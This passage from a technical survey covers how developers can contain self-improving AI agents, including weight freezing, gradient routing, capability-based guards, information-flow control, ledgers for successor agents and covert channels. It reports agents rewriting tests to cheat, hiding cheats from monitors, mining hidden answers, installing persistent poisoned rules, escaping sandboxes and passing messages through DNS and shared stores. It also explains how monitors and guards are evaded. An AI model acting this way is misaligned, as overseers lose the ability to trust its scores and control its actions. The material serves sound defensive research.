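A rank-16 adapter is limited to responding to 16 of the 4,096 independent directions an input can have, but training determines which 16. The layer's altered output also feeds into later layers, changing what they compute even though their weights stay the same. Freezing whole layers has the same weakness, because a frozen layer's output still depends on its input from earlier layers. In the terms used earlier, the training process has no permission to write to W but has authority over what the layer computes.

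Freezing the original weights W guarantees that the host can undo the training exactly. If the host removes the adapter BA, the layer computes Wx again. The host loses this guarantee if it merges the adapter into the weights, as developers often do to save computation, and keeps no copy of W.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An adapter might affect more than the task it was trained on. In 2025, researchers found cases in which training on one narrow task changed a model's behavior much more widely, and called this emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers all contained security flaws. Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated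 to programming, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of such answers was about 50%.

Training on secure code didn't have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for a class. The insecure code was identical in both cases, so the effect seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant that wrote them.

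A very small editable part is enough to produce emergent misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), which questions how robust this effect is, uses a 2025 setup that produces it in a 14-billion-parameter model with a single rank-1 adapter and all the original weights frozen. A rank-1 adapter on a square matrix of that model's width, 5,120, would have 10,240 parameters, fewer than one for every million in the model.

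*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found the effect consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and stopping training early usually avoided it while keeping over 90% of the performance on the task. Betley and colleagues had been more doubtful about early stopping, because their model was still improving at its task while the misalignment grew. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules and found no strong run that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. These disagreements matter to someone who trains a model carefully, but a guard has to assume the worse case, because an editing process that controls the training can train for longer.

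Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared a restriction on weights with a restriction on what the network computes. Nadaf first had a 14-billion-parameter model read identical answers under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. The difference showed up along a few directions in the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. Nadaf then trained the model on harmful examples in two ways:

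| Where the directions were removed during training | Misaligned answers without removal | Misaligned answers with removal |
|---|---|---|
| From the weight gradients | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| From the activations | 27.7% | 0.0% |

Restricting the weight updates had no effect, presumably because other updates could produce the same activations. Restricting the activations worked, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. The result comes from one model. Using a related method, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized changes to chosen internal features. This suppressed misalignment during one pass through the training data, but the misalignment gradually returned with longer training.

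### Finding the weights to protect

A developer might hope to find the weights responsible for a fact or a behavior and protect only those. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this idea for facts. They used causal tracing, which works roughly as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and record its activations. In their example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
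2. Add random noise to the words "Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the recorded activations in one group of layers. If the probability recovers, those layers appear to carry the fact.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and then tried to overwrite each fact by editing one layer at a time. The tracing results did little to predict which edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

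On average, edits achieved at least 96% of the possible change in every layer tested except the last. If a guard froze only the layer where a fact appears to be stored, an editing process could therefore still overwrite the fact by changing one of many other layers.

Later results are mixed. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), tracing results correlated closely with the best layers for editing in one model (0.98) but much less in another (0.33). In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) got more durable edits with fewer side effects by training only the components that look up a fact than by training components chosen by other methods. Better localization can thus help an edit succeed, but protection requires that no edit elsewhere in the model would succeed.

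Freezing parts of a model has given only limited protection to safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) identified the neurons most important for refusals and froze them during further training. This worked only when the further training used ten examples and more than half of those neurons were frozen. With more examples, training may have built new routes around the frozen neurons. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) had more success by freezing the bottom layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. An attack that also used only ten examples succeeded 99.80% of the time with no layers frozen, 79.61% with three and 1.15% with six.

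Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical reason why harmless training can damage refusals. They assume that the safety behavior depends mostly on a few sensitive directions in the space of all weights, and that training at first moves at right angles to them. If the training objective is curved in a certain way, the path still bends toward the sensitive directions. Early in training, the damage then grows at least in proportion to

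λ γ² t⁴

where λ measures how sensitive the behavior is, γ how strongly the path bends, and t the training time. Doubling the training time multiplies this bound by 16. An exact mask on the sensitive directions would stop movement along them. But the developer has to calculate those directions before training, and other directions may become sensitive as the remaining weights change.

### Training a network to keep functions apart

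All these methods try to divide a network after ordinary training has mixed its functions together. Gradient routing controls where the network learns things during training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which masks the gradients from each training example to control which region of the network learns from it. The developer can then delete a chosen region and, ideally, only what the network learned there.

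Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, used a version of this method to make biology removable from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia. They set aside one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer, and trained as follows:

| Training text | Removable weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as biology | Updated | Unchanged |
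| Unlabeled | Updated | Updated |
| Labeled as another subject | Switched off and unchanged | Updated |

After training, the removable weights were set to zero, and the model was retrained on biology to test whether the knowledge was gone. It took 350 steps to recover the knowledge, the same as a model that had never seen articles on biology or related subjects. A model that had learned biology normally and then "unlearned" it by a standard method took 50. Training with removable weights required about 5% more computation to reach the same general knowledge.

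Labels are never complete, but routing partly makes up for this. Once the removable region handles a subject, unlabeled text on that subject tends to update that region too, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption. In a smaller English and Spanish model, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million words and word fragments of Spanish unlabeled. After they removed the region, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 words and word fragments, or 0.7% of the unlabeled Spanish.

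Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several removable modules and to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Their "access control" decides which users get which of a model's abilities. Each layer adds up the outputs of its modules:

output = E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m₅E₅(h)

E₁ is a shared core, h is the layer's input, and each m is a switch set to 1 or 0 to turn the module for a subject, such as virology, on or off. Four switches give 16 versions of the model from one training run. With only half the training data labeled, the model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model after 60% of its training. Models trained without the labeled data on those subjects did as well as an ordinary model after 85% of its training, so routing removed considerably more of the capability.

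The separation isn't exact. In Roland and colleagues' tests with 800-million-parameter models, half the batches on a special subject also updated the core. Routing therefore separates functions fairly well but doesn't keep the shared weights fixed, the opposite of LoRA. Roland and colleagues did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that clean separation may be impossible when a wanted ability overlaps with an unwanted one. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) supports this warning. It found that removing knowledge from models did less harm to their other knowledge when their internal representations overlapped less.

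*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the setting closest to a self-improving agent. The researchers added two adapters to a frozen 8-billion-parameter model and trained them on arithmetic puzzles. The model had to return a solution and a program to test it, and it earned a reward if the solution passed. It could cheat by rewriting the test. A monitor caught tests that always passed but missed subtler cheats, such as deleting one of the puzzle's rules from the test. When the monitor caught a cheat, only the second adapter learned from that attempt, and the researchers removed that adapter after training.

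The finished model almost never cheated, and it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before. When Ward and colleagues instead used the monitor to reduce the reward, the model stopped using the cheats the monitor could see but used a hidden one in about 26% of attempts. Routing can fail if the visible cheats don't resemble the hidden ones, and models trained with it often did worse on the intended task than models trained with a penalty. The monitor is also part of the trusted base, because it decides which part of the model learns from each attempt.

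These experiments measure what a network does when a module is off. While the module is on, its output is added to that of the other weights, just as BAx is, so a process with permission to rewrite the module could still change any behavior. Such modules could still be useful for a self-improving agent, because the host could store what the agent learns in each round in a separate module and keep control over turning each one on or off.

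### Training data and rewards as a route to the weights

An editing process may be able to change weights without a reference to any of them. If D is the training data and L the error on it, one step of training is

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ; D)

The training program writes θ, but whoever writes D influences the result. Capabilities alone don't prevent this kind of confused deputy.

If the host in the example starts training the model on the logs after each round, the proposer can also influence the weights, because it can already add text to the logs through the tools it writes.

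The host could try to filter the training data, but harmful data doesn't always look harmful. Betley and colleagues instructed a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued lists of numbers, then trained GPT-4o on the lists without that instruction. GPT-4o became misaligned, especially when questions had a similar format to the training examples. These lists often contained numbers with obvious associations, such as 666. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a stricter test, in which a misaligned model generated the lists and researchers removed every list containing any of 34 such numbers. Training on the remaining lists could still cause misalignment.

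*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general this second effect is, attributing it to the use of LoRA. Even if so, the effect would still matter here, because LoRA is a likely choice for a developer who wants to keep the original weights frozen.

A model that cannot edit its weights directly can still influence them through the reward used in training. In the puzzles that Ward and colleagues used, the model could not access its own weights, but it could access the test that helped decide its reward. It cheated in 4.7% of attempts at the start, and in most attempts after training without any safeguard.

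A calculation of reach should therefore count the right to supply training data or rewards as a right to write to the weights. The host could train only on data that the proposer can't influence, but the agent would then learn nothing from its own work. If the developer wants the agent to learn from its work, the host can at least confine each round of training to a new adapter and test the result before keeping it.

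## Harm done through permitted edits

A guard that works perfectly limits the proposer to editing the prompt, memory, tools and improvement code. The proposer can still do a lot of harm with those edits, because the guard cannot distinguish good edits from bad ones.

### Using a right for the wrong purpose

A capability determines which operations a process may carry out, but not whether a particular use of them is right. In Alhindi's tests, the attacks that got past seL4 used only functions that the user's task needed. About half of them used the function for sending money, with the attacker as the recipient.

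The proposer has the same freedom. It needs a capability to write to the search tool to repair it. With that capability, it could make the tool skip every file marked "deprecated". This would remove clutter on the test tasks but hide code that a later user needs to find. It could happen without an attacker, since models also misread what users want.

Operations that are harmless on their own can also cause harm in combination. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent that is allowed to read a company's internal data and write reports uses both permissions to leak secrets.

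One reply is to check the details of each call. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose rules cover a function's arguments as well as its name. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out an emailed to-do list. The tasks are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a messaging service. The rules end up allowing the agent to read exactly 20 emails and to send Slack messages only to that user. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, but no rule allows the agent to send email, so the call fails.

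A language model writes these rules and updates them as the agent learns more about its task, so planted text could fool it too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions, to compare each new policy P′ with the current policy P:

P′ is a narrowing ⟺ P allows every call that P′ allows

In Progent, an update that narrows permissions takes effect immediately, while one that expands them needs approval, either from a person or from a setting chosen in advance. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval, and the success rate of attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent doesn't cover attacks that change only what the agent tells the user, and that its guarantees are only as good as its rules.

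Argument checks work better for payments than for edits. A rule can check a payment's recipient against a list and its amount against a limit, but the main argument of an edit is a whole program. The host could reject a search tool that is too long or that loads the network library, but no simple rule can determine whether the tool finds the right files.

### Tracking where the data came from

Another reply is to track the provenance of data, as Rajani and colleagues proposed for confused deputies. CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this with two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a paper that extends it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't give the first model instructions. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources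 and permitted readers. (CaMeL calls these labels "capabilities", but they describe data and are not references that a program uses to act.)

Before each tool call, a policy checks the arguments and their labels. It can block a payment if the recipient's account number came from an email, which would stop the attacks on the payment function described above. It can also stop an agent from putting sensitive data in a permitted email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox alone would miss this leak.

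Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a related system called FIDES. It labels data as trusted or untrusted, and also records who may read it. When an agent combines two pieces of data, x and y, the result is trusted only if both are, and

readers(result) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ann and Bob may read one document and Bob and Carol may read another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

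A strict policy blocks any consequential action once the model has read untrusted text, which would prevent much useful work. FIDES therefore puts untrusted results in variables that the model can pass along without reading. If the model needs information from a variable, a separate model without tools extracts it in a fixed format. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Under the same kind of enforcement, it completed 16% more tasks than a basic agent when both used OpenAI's o1 model. With the policy checks off, practical attacks worked against FIDES too, so the protection depends on both the policy and the labels.

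In the example agent, the logs are untrusted because they contain text from users' projects. Under a strict policy, a proposer that has read them could not edit anything. The host could instead give the proposer a fixed summary, such as the name of each failing tool and the number of failures. But Shah and Kathrotia report that automated improvement stalls near its starting point when the improver sees only scores or short summaries, and does better when it can search the full records. A developer who adopts the strict policy may therefore have to accept less improvement.

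### An untouched evaluator can return a false score

An edit to something a protected part reads or runs can change how that part behaves. Suppose the agent has a small tool that compares two pieces of text while ignoring spaces and punctuation. The evaluator has to compare answers the same way, so a developer lets the evaluator process run this tool instead of writing the function twice.

Later the proposer finds that line numbers cause false mismatches in its searches, and changes the tool to ignore digits as well. The change makes sense for searching, but in the evaluator the answers "42" and "17" both become empty text and count as equal, so every arithmetic problem gets full marks. The evaluator's own files haven't changed, so a hash check on them would still pass.

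A developer can look for such dependencies in the access matrix. Let W be the parts that the proposer can write to, and U the parts that the evaluator process reads or runs. In the original design,

- W = {system prompt, memory, tools, improvement code}
- U = {evaluator, logs}

These sets have nothing in common. When the developer shares the comparison tool, "tools" joins U and the overlap appears.

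The overlap shows only direct dependencies. To find indirect ones, the developer can run Alhindi's whole-team check with arrows for code as well as text. Even in the original matrix, the check would find the path through the runner and the logs that lets a tool report false results.

The right repair depends on the arrow. Giving the evaluator its own protected copy of the comparison function removes that arrow entirely. The evaluator still needs some record of what the agent produced, but it can run the tests on the finished software itself and ignore any claim in the logs that they passed.

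Capabilities make this search more reliable because a process can depend only on the references it holds. With ambient authority, the developer would have to watch which files the evaluator process opens, and might miss a settings file that it opens only after an error.

The host needs the same examination, because it reads the draft when it copies, tests and installs it. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) reports on research that the company Pillar Security published in July 2026. In that research, coding agents stayed inside their sandboxes while trusted programs outside acted on files the agents had written.

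A score can also be false because the agent has seen the answers. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that HyperAgents removed the hidden tests and model solutions from the agent's working folder but left them in the project's version history, where the agent found them in some early runs. The developers of HyperAgents confirmed the problem and the proposed fix of deleting the history from the agent's container. A list of what the proposer can write would not have revealed this leak, so the developer also needs to list everything the tested agent can read.

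### Edits that raise the score and damage learning

Even an accurate score can mislead if the system uses it to choose among many edits, because with enough attempts, some edits will fit the quirks of the test tasks. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which unrestricted self-improvement got the highest score on the tasks used for development, but gained almost nothing on other benchmarks and more than doubled the number of tokens used per task.

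Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study this problem mathematically in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. In their simplest example, a learner answers yes or no for numbers between −1 and 1 by checking whether a polynomial is positive. It may raise the polynomial's degree by one whenever this improves its utility, for instance by fitting the available examples better. Each edit looks reasonable, but a polynomial of degree 19 can fit any set of answers to 20 different numbers, even answers chosen by coin toss. A perfect score on those 20 examples would then be no evidence that the learner will answer correctly for the next number.

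The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which a family of predictors can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For polynomials up to degree d, it is d + 1. Let G contain every predictor that the learner's own edits could lead to. The main theorem concerns a guarantee that enough examples will bring the learner close to the best predictor in G, whatever process generates the examples:

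the guarantee exists ⟺ VC(G) ≤ K for some finite K

A limit on the learner must cover the whole set of versions that edits can reach, not just each version separately. For example, a version that can use only one fixed lookup table has no flexibility, so its VC dimension is zero. But if the edits can reach every possible table, G can fit anything and the guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem leads to a rule with two gates. An edit must keep the learner inside a family, fixed in advance, whose VC dimension is at most K. It must also reduce the error on a separate validation set by a clear margin:

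new error ≤ old error − (2ε + τ)

Here ε is the largest likely difference between a measured error and the true error. The rule subtracts it twice because the old error might be measured too high and the new one too low. With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 40%, the lowest possible error is 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the system can accept at most 15 edits.

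The margin is demanding. For n validation examples and an allowed failure probability δ, it grows roughly as

ε ≈ √((K + log(1/δ)) / n)

If K = 50 and δ = 0.05, and we ignore a constant factor that the formula leaves out, then ε is about 0.07 with 10,000 examples, so an edit has to cut the error by nearly 15 percentage points plus τ to pass. With 40 examples, the number of final test tasks in Shah and Kathrotia's experiment, ε is greater than 1 and no edit could pass.

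Choosing K is also hard for an agent that writes programs. A family of N predictors has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, so a cap on program length gives a finite limit. But a tool of 200 lines with 80 one-byte characters each can hold 128,000 bits. With that number as K, the host would need about 13 million validation tasks to bring ε to 0.1. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finding useful ways to measure capacity remains an open problem when an agent changes several parts at once.

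The theorem describes the worst case, and modern neural networks often learn much better than such bounds predict. An agent without a cap may therefore still improve, but without this guarantee. The proofs also assume that the training and validation examples are independent samples from one fixed source. This assumption fails when the tasks change between rounds or an attacker supplies them.

The two-gate rule protects learning only if the agent can't weaken the gates, so the host should use the access guard to protect K, the margin and the validation set. An agent with write access to these settings could raise its score most easily by relaxing them.

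### Poisoned tasks and rules that persist

An attacker may be able to make an agent install bad rules without write access to it. Roesner and Kohno tested this on the Darwin Gödel Machine, HyperAgents and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA). They gave each agent programming tasks that it could pass only by leaving out a routine security check, then let it improve itself. Afterwards they tested the agents on ten ordinary tasks that needed the check, with three attempts at each.

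SICA and HyperAgents wrote instructions telling themselves to leave the check out. All 30 new solutions from the five runs on these two systems lacked it, whereas every solution included the check when they improved themselves on clean tasks. The Darwin Gödel Machine was harder to poison because its standard instructions call for general improvements and discourage changes aimed at particular tasks. The attack worked only after Roesner and Kohno changed those instructions, and then with only one of three language models.

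No process exceeded its permissions in these experiments. The agents were allowed to edit their own instructions or tools, and the scoring program correctly reported that they passed the tasks. Whoever supplies the tasks can therefore influence every editable part, much as someone who supplies training data can influence the weights. The example agent's access matrix has no row for task suppliers.

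SICA also has three model-based reviewers that examine each proposed change, but they did not stop the harmful rules. In one run the agent called its own rule a "security anti-pattern", but the reviewers asked only for simpler wording and the rule stayed. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer whose only job was to reject insecure changes. In the first round, this reviewer approved the rule on the grounds that the agent needed it to pass the tests, and half of the solutions to new tasks were insecure. In the next round it required that the check be restored, and all the solutions were secure. One short run with one model is weak evidence of how often such a reviewer would succeed.

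The title of the study refers to Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". Thompson described a compiler with two hidden changes. One inserted a backdoor when the compiler translated the program that checks passwords. The other inserted both changes again when the compiler translated a new version of itself. A programmer could remove every trace of the attack from the compiler's source code, recompile it, and still get a compromised compiler.

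A self-improving agent resembles this compiler because the current version writes the next one. To find out whether the poison would survive, Roesner and Kohno took one affected agent from each system and let it continue improving on different tasks. They then counted the new solutions that lacked the check:

| Tasks used for further improvement | Darwin Gödel Machine (changed instructions) | SICA | HyperAgents |
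|---|---|---|---|
| The poisoned tasks again | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Clean tasks of the same kind | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| A general security benchmark with one added task | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Tasks designed to remove this flaw | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Clean tasks didn't help because the bad rule didn't lower the score, so the agent had no incentive to delete it. The tasks in the last row did create an incentive, but designing them required knowing the flaw. Only HyperAgents deleted the rule completely. SICA kept it in a weaker form, and the Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool without removing the unsafe one.

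The comparison with Thompson also has limits, because his attack was certain to work and left nothing in the source code. These agents stored their bad rules as readable text or code, so someone who reviewed the prompt and tools with security in mind could have found them. The host can also restore a version from before the poisoned tasks, but the agent then loses everything it has learned since.

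Access control can make harmful rules easier to remove. The host could give the proposer a view of the memory that labels each new rule with the round and the task supplier it came from. If a supplier turns out to be malicious, the host can find and remove the rules that came from its tasks, though later edits may have copied the same ideas elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia similarly recommend treating saved memories and learned rules as untrusted input and recording their origin.

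They also describe how unsafe versions can survive without an attacker. If a developer tightens the safety rules, the scores of archived versions become out of date. A version that would fail the new rules may keep a high score, and the system may choose it as the parent of the next version. The host should therefore retest archived versions whenever the rules change.

### Building a successor

If a developer protects the improvement code, the proposer can no longer change its own program, but it can still read that program, copy it, change a few lines and save the result as a new tool. When the runner runs the tool, it is running a changed version of the proposer, even though nobody has edited the protected file. If the tool can also send text to the model, it has everything the original had.

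Self-modification is a special case of writing and running a program. A developer can't forbid a coding agent from writing and running programs without making it useless.

A successor that inherits only its creator's rights can't write to the evaluator either. But it may lack restraints that were part of the old program, such as a limit of one edit per round or an instruction to ask before deleting files. Any limit that must hold for successors has to be in the host or in the references.

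An agent can also get around a limit by creating several successors. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units of money and produces two new versions of itself. If each version passes a check and inherits its parent's rights, together they can spend 200. A rule that only compares each version with its parent would allow this, because neither has more rights than the parent.

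Their solution is a ledger outside the agents' control. When an agent splits, the ledger retires the parent and divides what remains of its budget B among the children:

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B − (amount already spent)

If the parent has spent 30 of its 100 units, the children can get at most 70 in total, so a split of 40 and 35 would be a ledger mistake. The retirement and the division happen in a single step, so a crash can't leave the parent and the children active together. If the host restores an old version, the ledger treats it as a new agent and doesn't refund what the old one spent.

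Zhu and Wang prove that these limits hold if every protected action passes through the ledger's checks and certain other conditions are met. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, including when they attached it to a modified tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine. But the prototype takes each caller's identity from a fixed list without verifying it, so a real system would need to add verification.

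In the example, the ledger should cover computing resources as well as money. The host could allow the proposer 1,000 model calls per round, including calls made by any process the proposer creates. On seL4, Alhindi gave each agent a fixed allowance of processor time and counted a tool's processor time against the agent that called it, so an agent couldn't get more time by passing work to tools.

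Credentials matter more than computing limits if the agent can reach the internet. With a password for a cloud service and a means of payment, the proposer could rent another computer and start a successor there. This would use no reference on the original machine, so the host's guard could not control what the successor edits. In Alhindi's system, a relay outside the agents adds the secret key to each request for the model, so the agents can use the model without holding a key that would work elsewhere.

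The host should also be the only process that can put a new version into service. A successor saved as text in the draft folder has no effect until something runs it. If the host controls which programs start, how much computing time they get and which credentials they can use, it can apply the same tests to a successor as to any other edit.

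## Failures of the guard itself

So far, the guard in the example has followed its rules exactly. Real guards run on flawed software, and the people who write their rules make mistakes.

### Flaws in the trusted base

If the kernel has a bug that lets any program write to another program's memory, the proposer can rewrite the evaluator without holding a reference to it. The access matrix would still show an empty cell for that pair.

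The chance of such a bug grows with the amount of code that has to be correct. If one line in 10,000 had a flaw that an attacker could use, a kernel the size of seL4 would have about one, and an operating system of 30 million lines would have about 3,000. The rate is only an illustration, and an agent can't reach all the code in a large system, but an attacker needs only one flaw. seL4's proofs are meant to rule out even that one, provided that their assumptions about the hardware and everything else hold.

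Self-improving agents mostly run in containers on ordinary operating systems. All the containers on a machine share its kernel, so the trusted base includes the whole kernel as well as the container software. A virtual machine has its own kernel, but it needs extra software to imitate a real computer's disks, network cards and screen. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the security company Trail of Bits, which concluded from tests with GPT-5.6-Cyber that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much code to contain an agent skilled at hacking.

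By contrast, *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the standard containers and virtual machines in Anthropic's products proved dependable, and that the part that failed was a network filter the company had written itself. Attackers have tested the standard parts for years, whereas the filter was new. The two accounts are compatible, since Trail of Bits set out to break a virtual machine and used a model suited to the job. In the example, the newest code in the trusted base is the code the developer wrote for this one agent, such as "readOnly", the membrane and the host.

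A guard can also start too late. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, people reported three flaws in Claude Code that let code run before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, the program read a project's settings file, which could name commands to run at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A host has the same flaw if it runs a draft's setup script with the host's own rights.

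The evidence for small, verified kernels is encouraging but limited. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, by Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, reports that seL4 withstood a full-scale attack exercise that no other software had withstood. That exercise took place years before AI agents could hack. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

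### Lampson's confinement problem

In 1973, Lampson asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure the program doesn't pass the data on. He called this the confinement problem. Miller and Shapiro compare it to buying a calculator from a manufacturer you don't trust. The calculator may get its sums wrong, but it can't send your figures to the manufacturer if no wires come out of the box.

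If the evaluator process uses the proposer's text-comparison tool on the secret answers, the tool must receive the answers without the proposer learning them. In Miller and Shapiro's solution, the customer, here the evaluator process, receives only the program's code and chooses which references to start it with. The evaluator process would start the tool with no references, give it two pieces of text and get back "same" or "different". If the proposer instead supplied a tool that was already running, the tool might hold a reference to the proposer, and the evaluator process could not tell whether it did.

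This closes every route that depends on references, but the evaluator process still has to report a score, and the score carries information. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions and the proposer learns only how many the agent got right. The score has 101 possible values, so each round reveals at most log₂ 101 ≈ 6.7 bits, and the proposer needs at least 16 rounds to work out every answer. If the proposer sees the result for each question, one round is enough. The host can limit this leak by reporting less or changing the questions.

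### How fast a covert channel can leak a key

Miller and Shapiro's solution leaves out covert channels, which are routes that nobody built for communication. Suppose a tool that the proposer wrote runs inside the storage service from the macaroon example, perhaps to compress files, and can read the service's 256-bit secret key K. The tool can send bits by keeping the processor busy for a second for each 1 and waiting a second for each 0. Another process that the proposer controls repeatedly times a short calculation and records a 1 whenever it runs slowly, so it receives the bits without any message passing along a reference.

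If the receiver misreads a fraction p of the bits, the most that each signal can carry, even with ideal error correction, is

C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With no errors, C is 1. With 11% errors, it is about 0.5. At one signal per second, the key takes this long:

```
no errors:     256 / 1    =  256 seconds  (about 4 minutes)
11% errors:    256 / 0.5  =  512 seconds  (about 8.5 minutes)
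```

The weights of a model with 14 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take about 7,100 years to send over the same error-free channel. Slowing a covert channel therefore protects large files much better than keys or test answers. The host can also give each process fixed time slots on the processor, though this slows processing somewhat.

The proposer could learn the test answers through a covert channel, but it couldn't gain an object reference to the evaluator that way. If the system used signed tokens instead, the proposer could also gain the right to edit by learning the signing key K through the channel, because anyone who knows K can make a valid token for any file.

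Agents have already communicated by simpler routes. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training runs of an internal model in September after an agent used DNS, the system for looking up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. In another passage, which Willison (2026) quotes, agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages. Both services were permitted for other purposes. A reach calculation that follows text could have found the shared store only if the developer had remembered to include it.

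### Boebert's argument and the data diode

Military systems often let information flow from people with "secret" clearance to people with "top secret" clearance, but not back. In 1984, Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine can't enforce this rule. In the example, the proposer is at the lower level and the evaluator process at the higher one. The proposer may send settings up to its comparison tool, but the answers must not come down. Boebert's attack would work as follows:

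1. The host creates a shared place where the proposer can write and the tool can read.
2. Instead of settings, the proposer leaves a capability to write to the draft memory.
3. The tool, running at the higher level, picks up this capability.
4. The tool writes the test answers into the draft memory, where the proposer reads them.

Each step follows the ordinary capability rules. Miller and Shapiro's reply is to put a small program, called a data diode, between the two levels. In the notation used earlier, it looks like this:

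```
to makeDiode():
    value = 0
    writer = object with
        write(n): if n is a whole number, value = n; else fail
    reader = object with
        read(): return value
    return writer, reader
```

The host gives the writer to the proposer and the reader to the tool. Step 2 now fails because the writer accepts only a whole number. The tool can't send anything back either, because the reader has no write operation. A version that accepted only plain text would work for longer settings.

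As with "readOnly", the danger looks possible from a diagram of references, and only the diode's code rules it out. Several later papers repeated the impossibility claim, citing Boebert, although a design called KeySafe had shown by 1989 how to enforce the rule on KeyKOS. In 2003, Miller and Shapiro quoted Boebert describing the original paper as "no more than an offhand remark".

The argument does hold for a machine on which the two levels share memory that can store both capabilities and data, and no program checks what passes between them. The diode works only if the tool starts with no other references to the proposer, and it does not block covert channels.

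### Grants that are too broad

Even a flawless guard enforces whatever policy people give it. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, reviewed a set of agent incidents in 2026 and found that most involved agents using network access that someone had granted deliberately or left open by mistake, not agents escaping a sandbox.

According to Willison, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking evaluations and at first identified three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude had entered real organizations' systems. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner.

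A grant can be too broad even if it names a single destination. Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that could contact only approved internet addresses. One was Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to work. An outside researcher showed that a file with hidden instructions could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The filter let the documents through because their destination was an approved address.

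Anthropic concluded that approving an address is a "capability grant" for everything a program can do there. It changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the session's own token. Similarly, a self-improving agent that can download packages from a public site may also be able to publish packages there, unless the host separates the two rights.

### Approval by habit

Claude Code originally asked the user before each write, command or network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that people paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests were presumably harmless. A sandbox that allowed writing in the project folder and blocked the network by default cut the number of requests by 84%.

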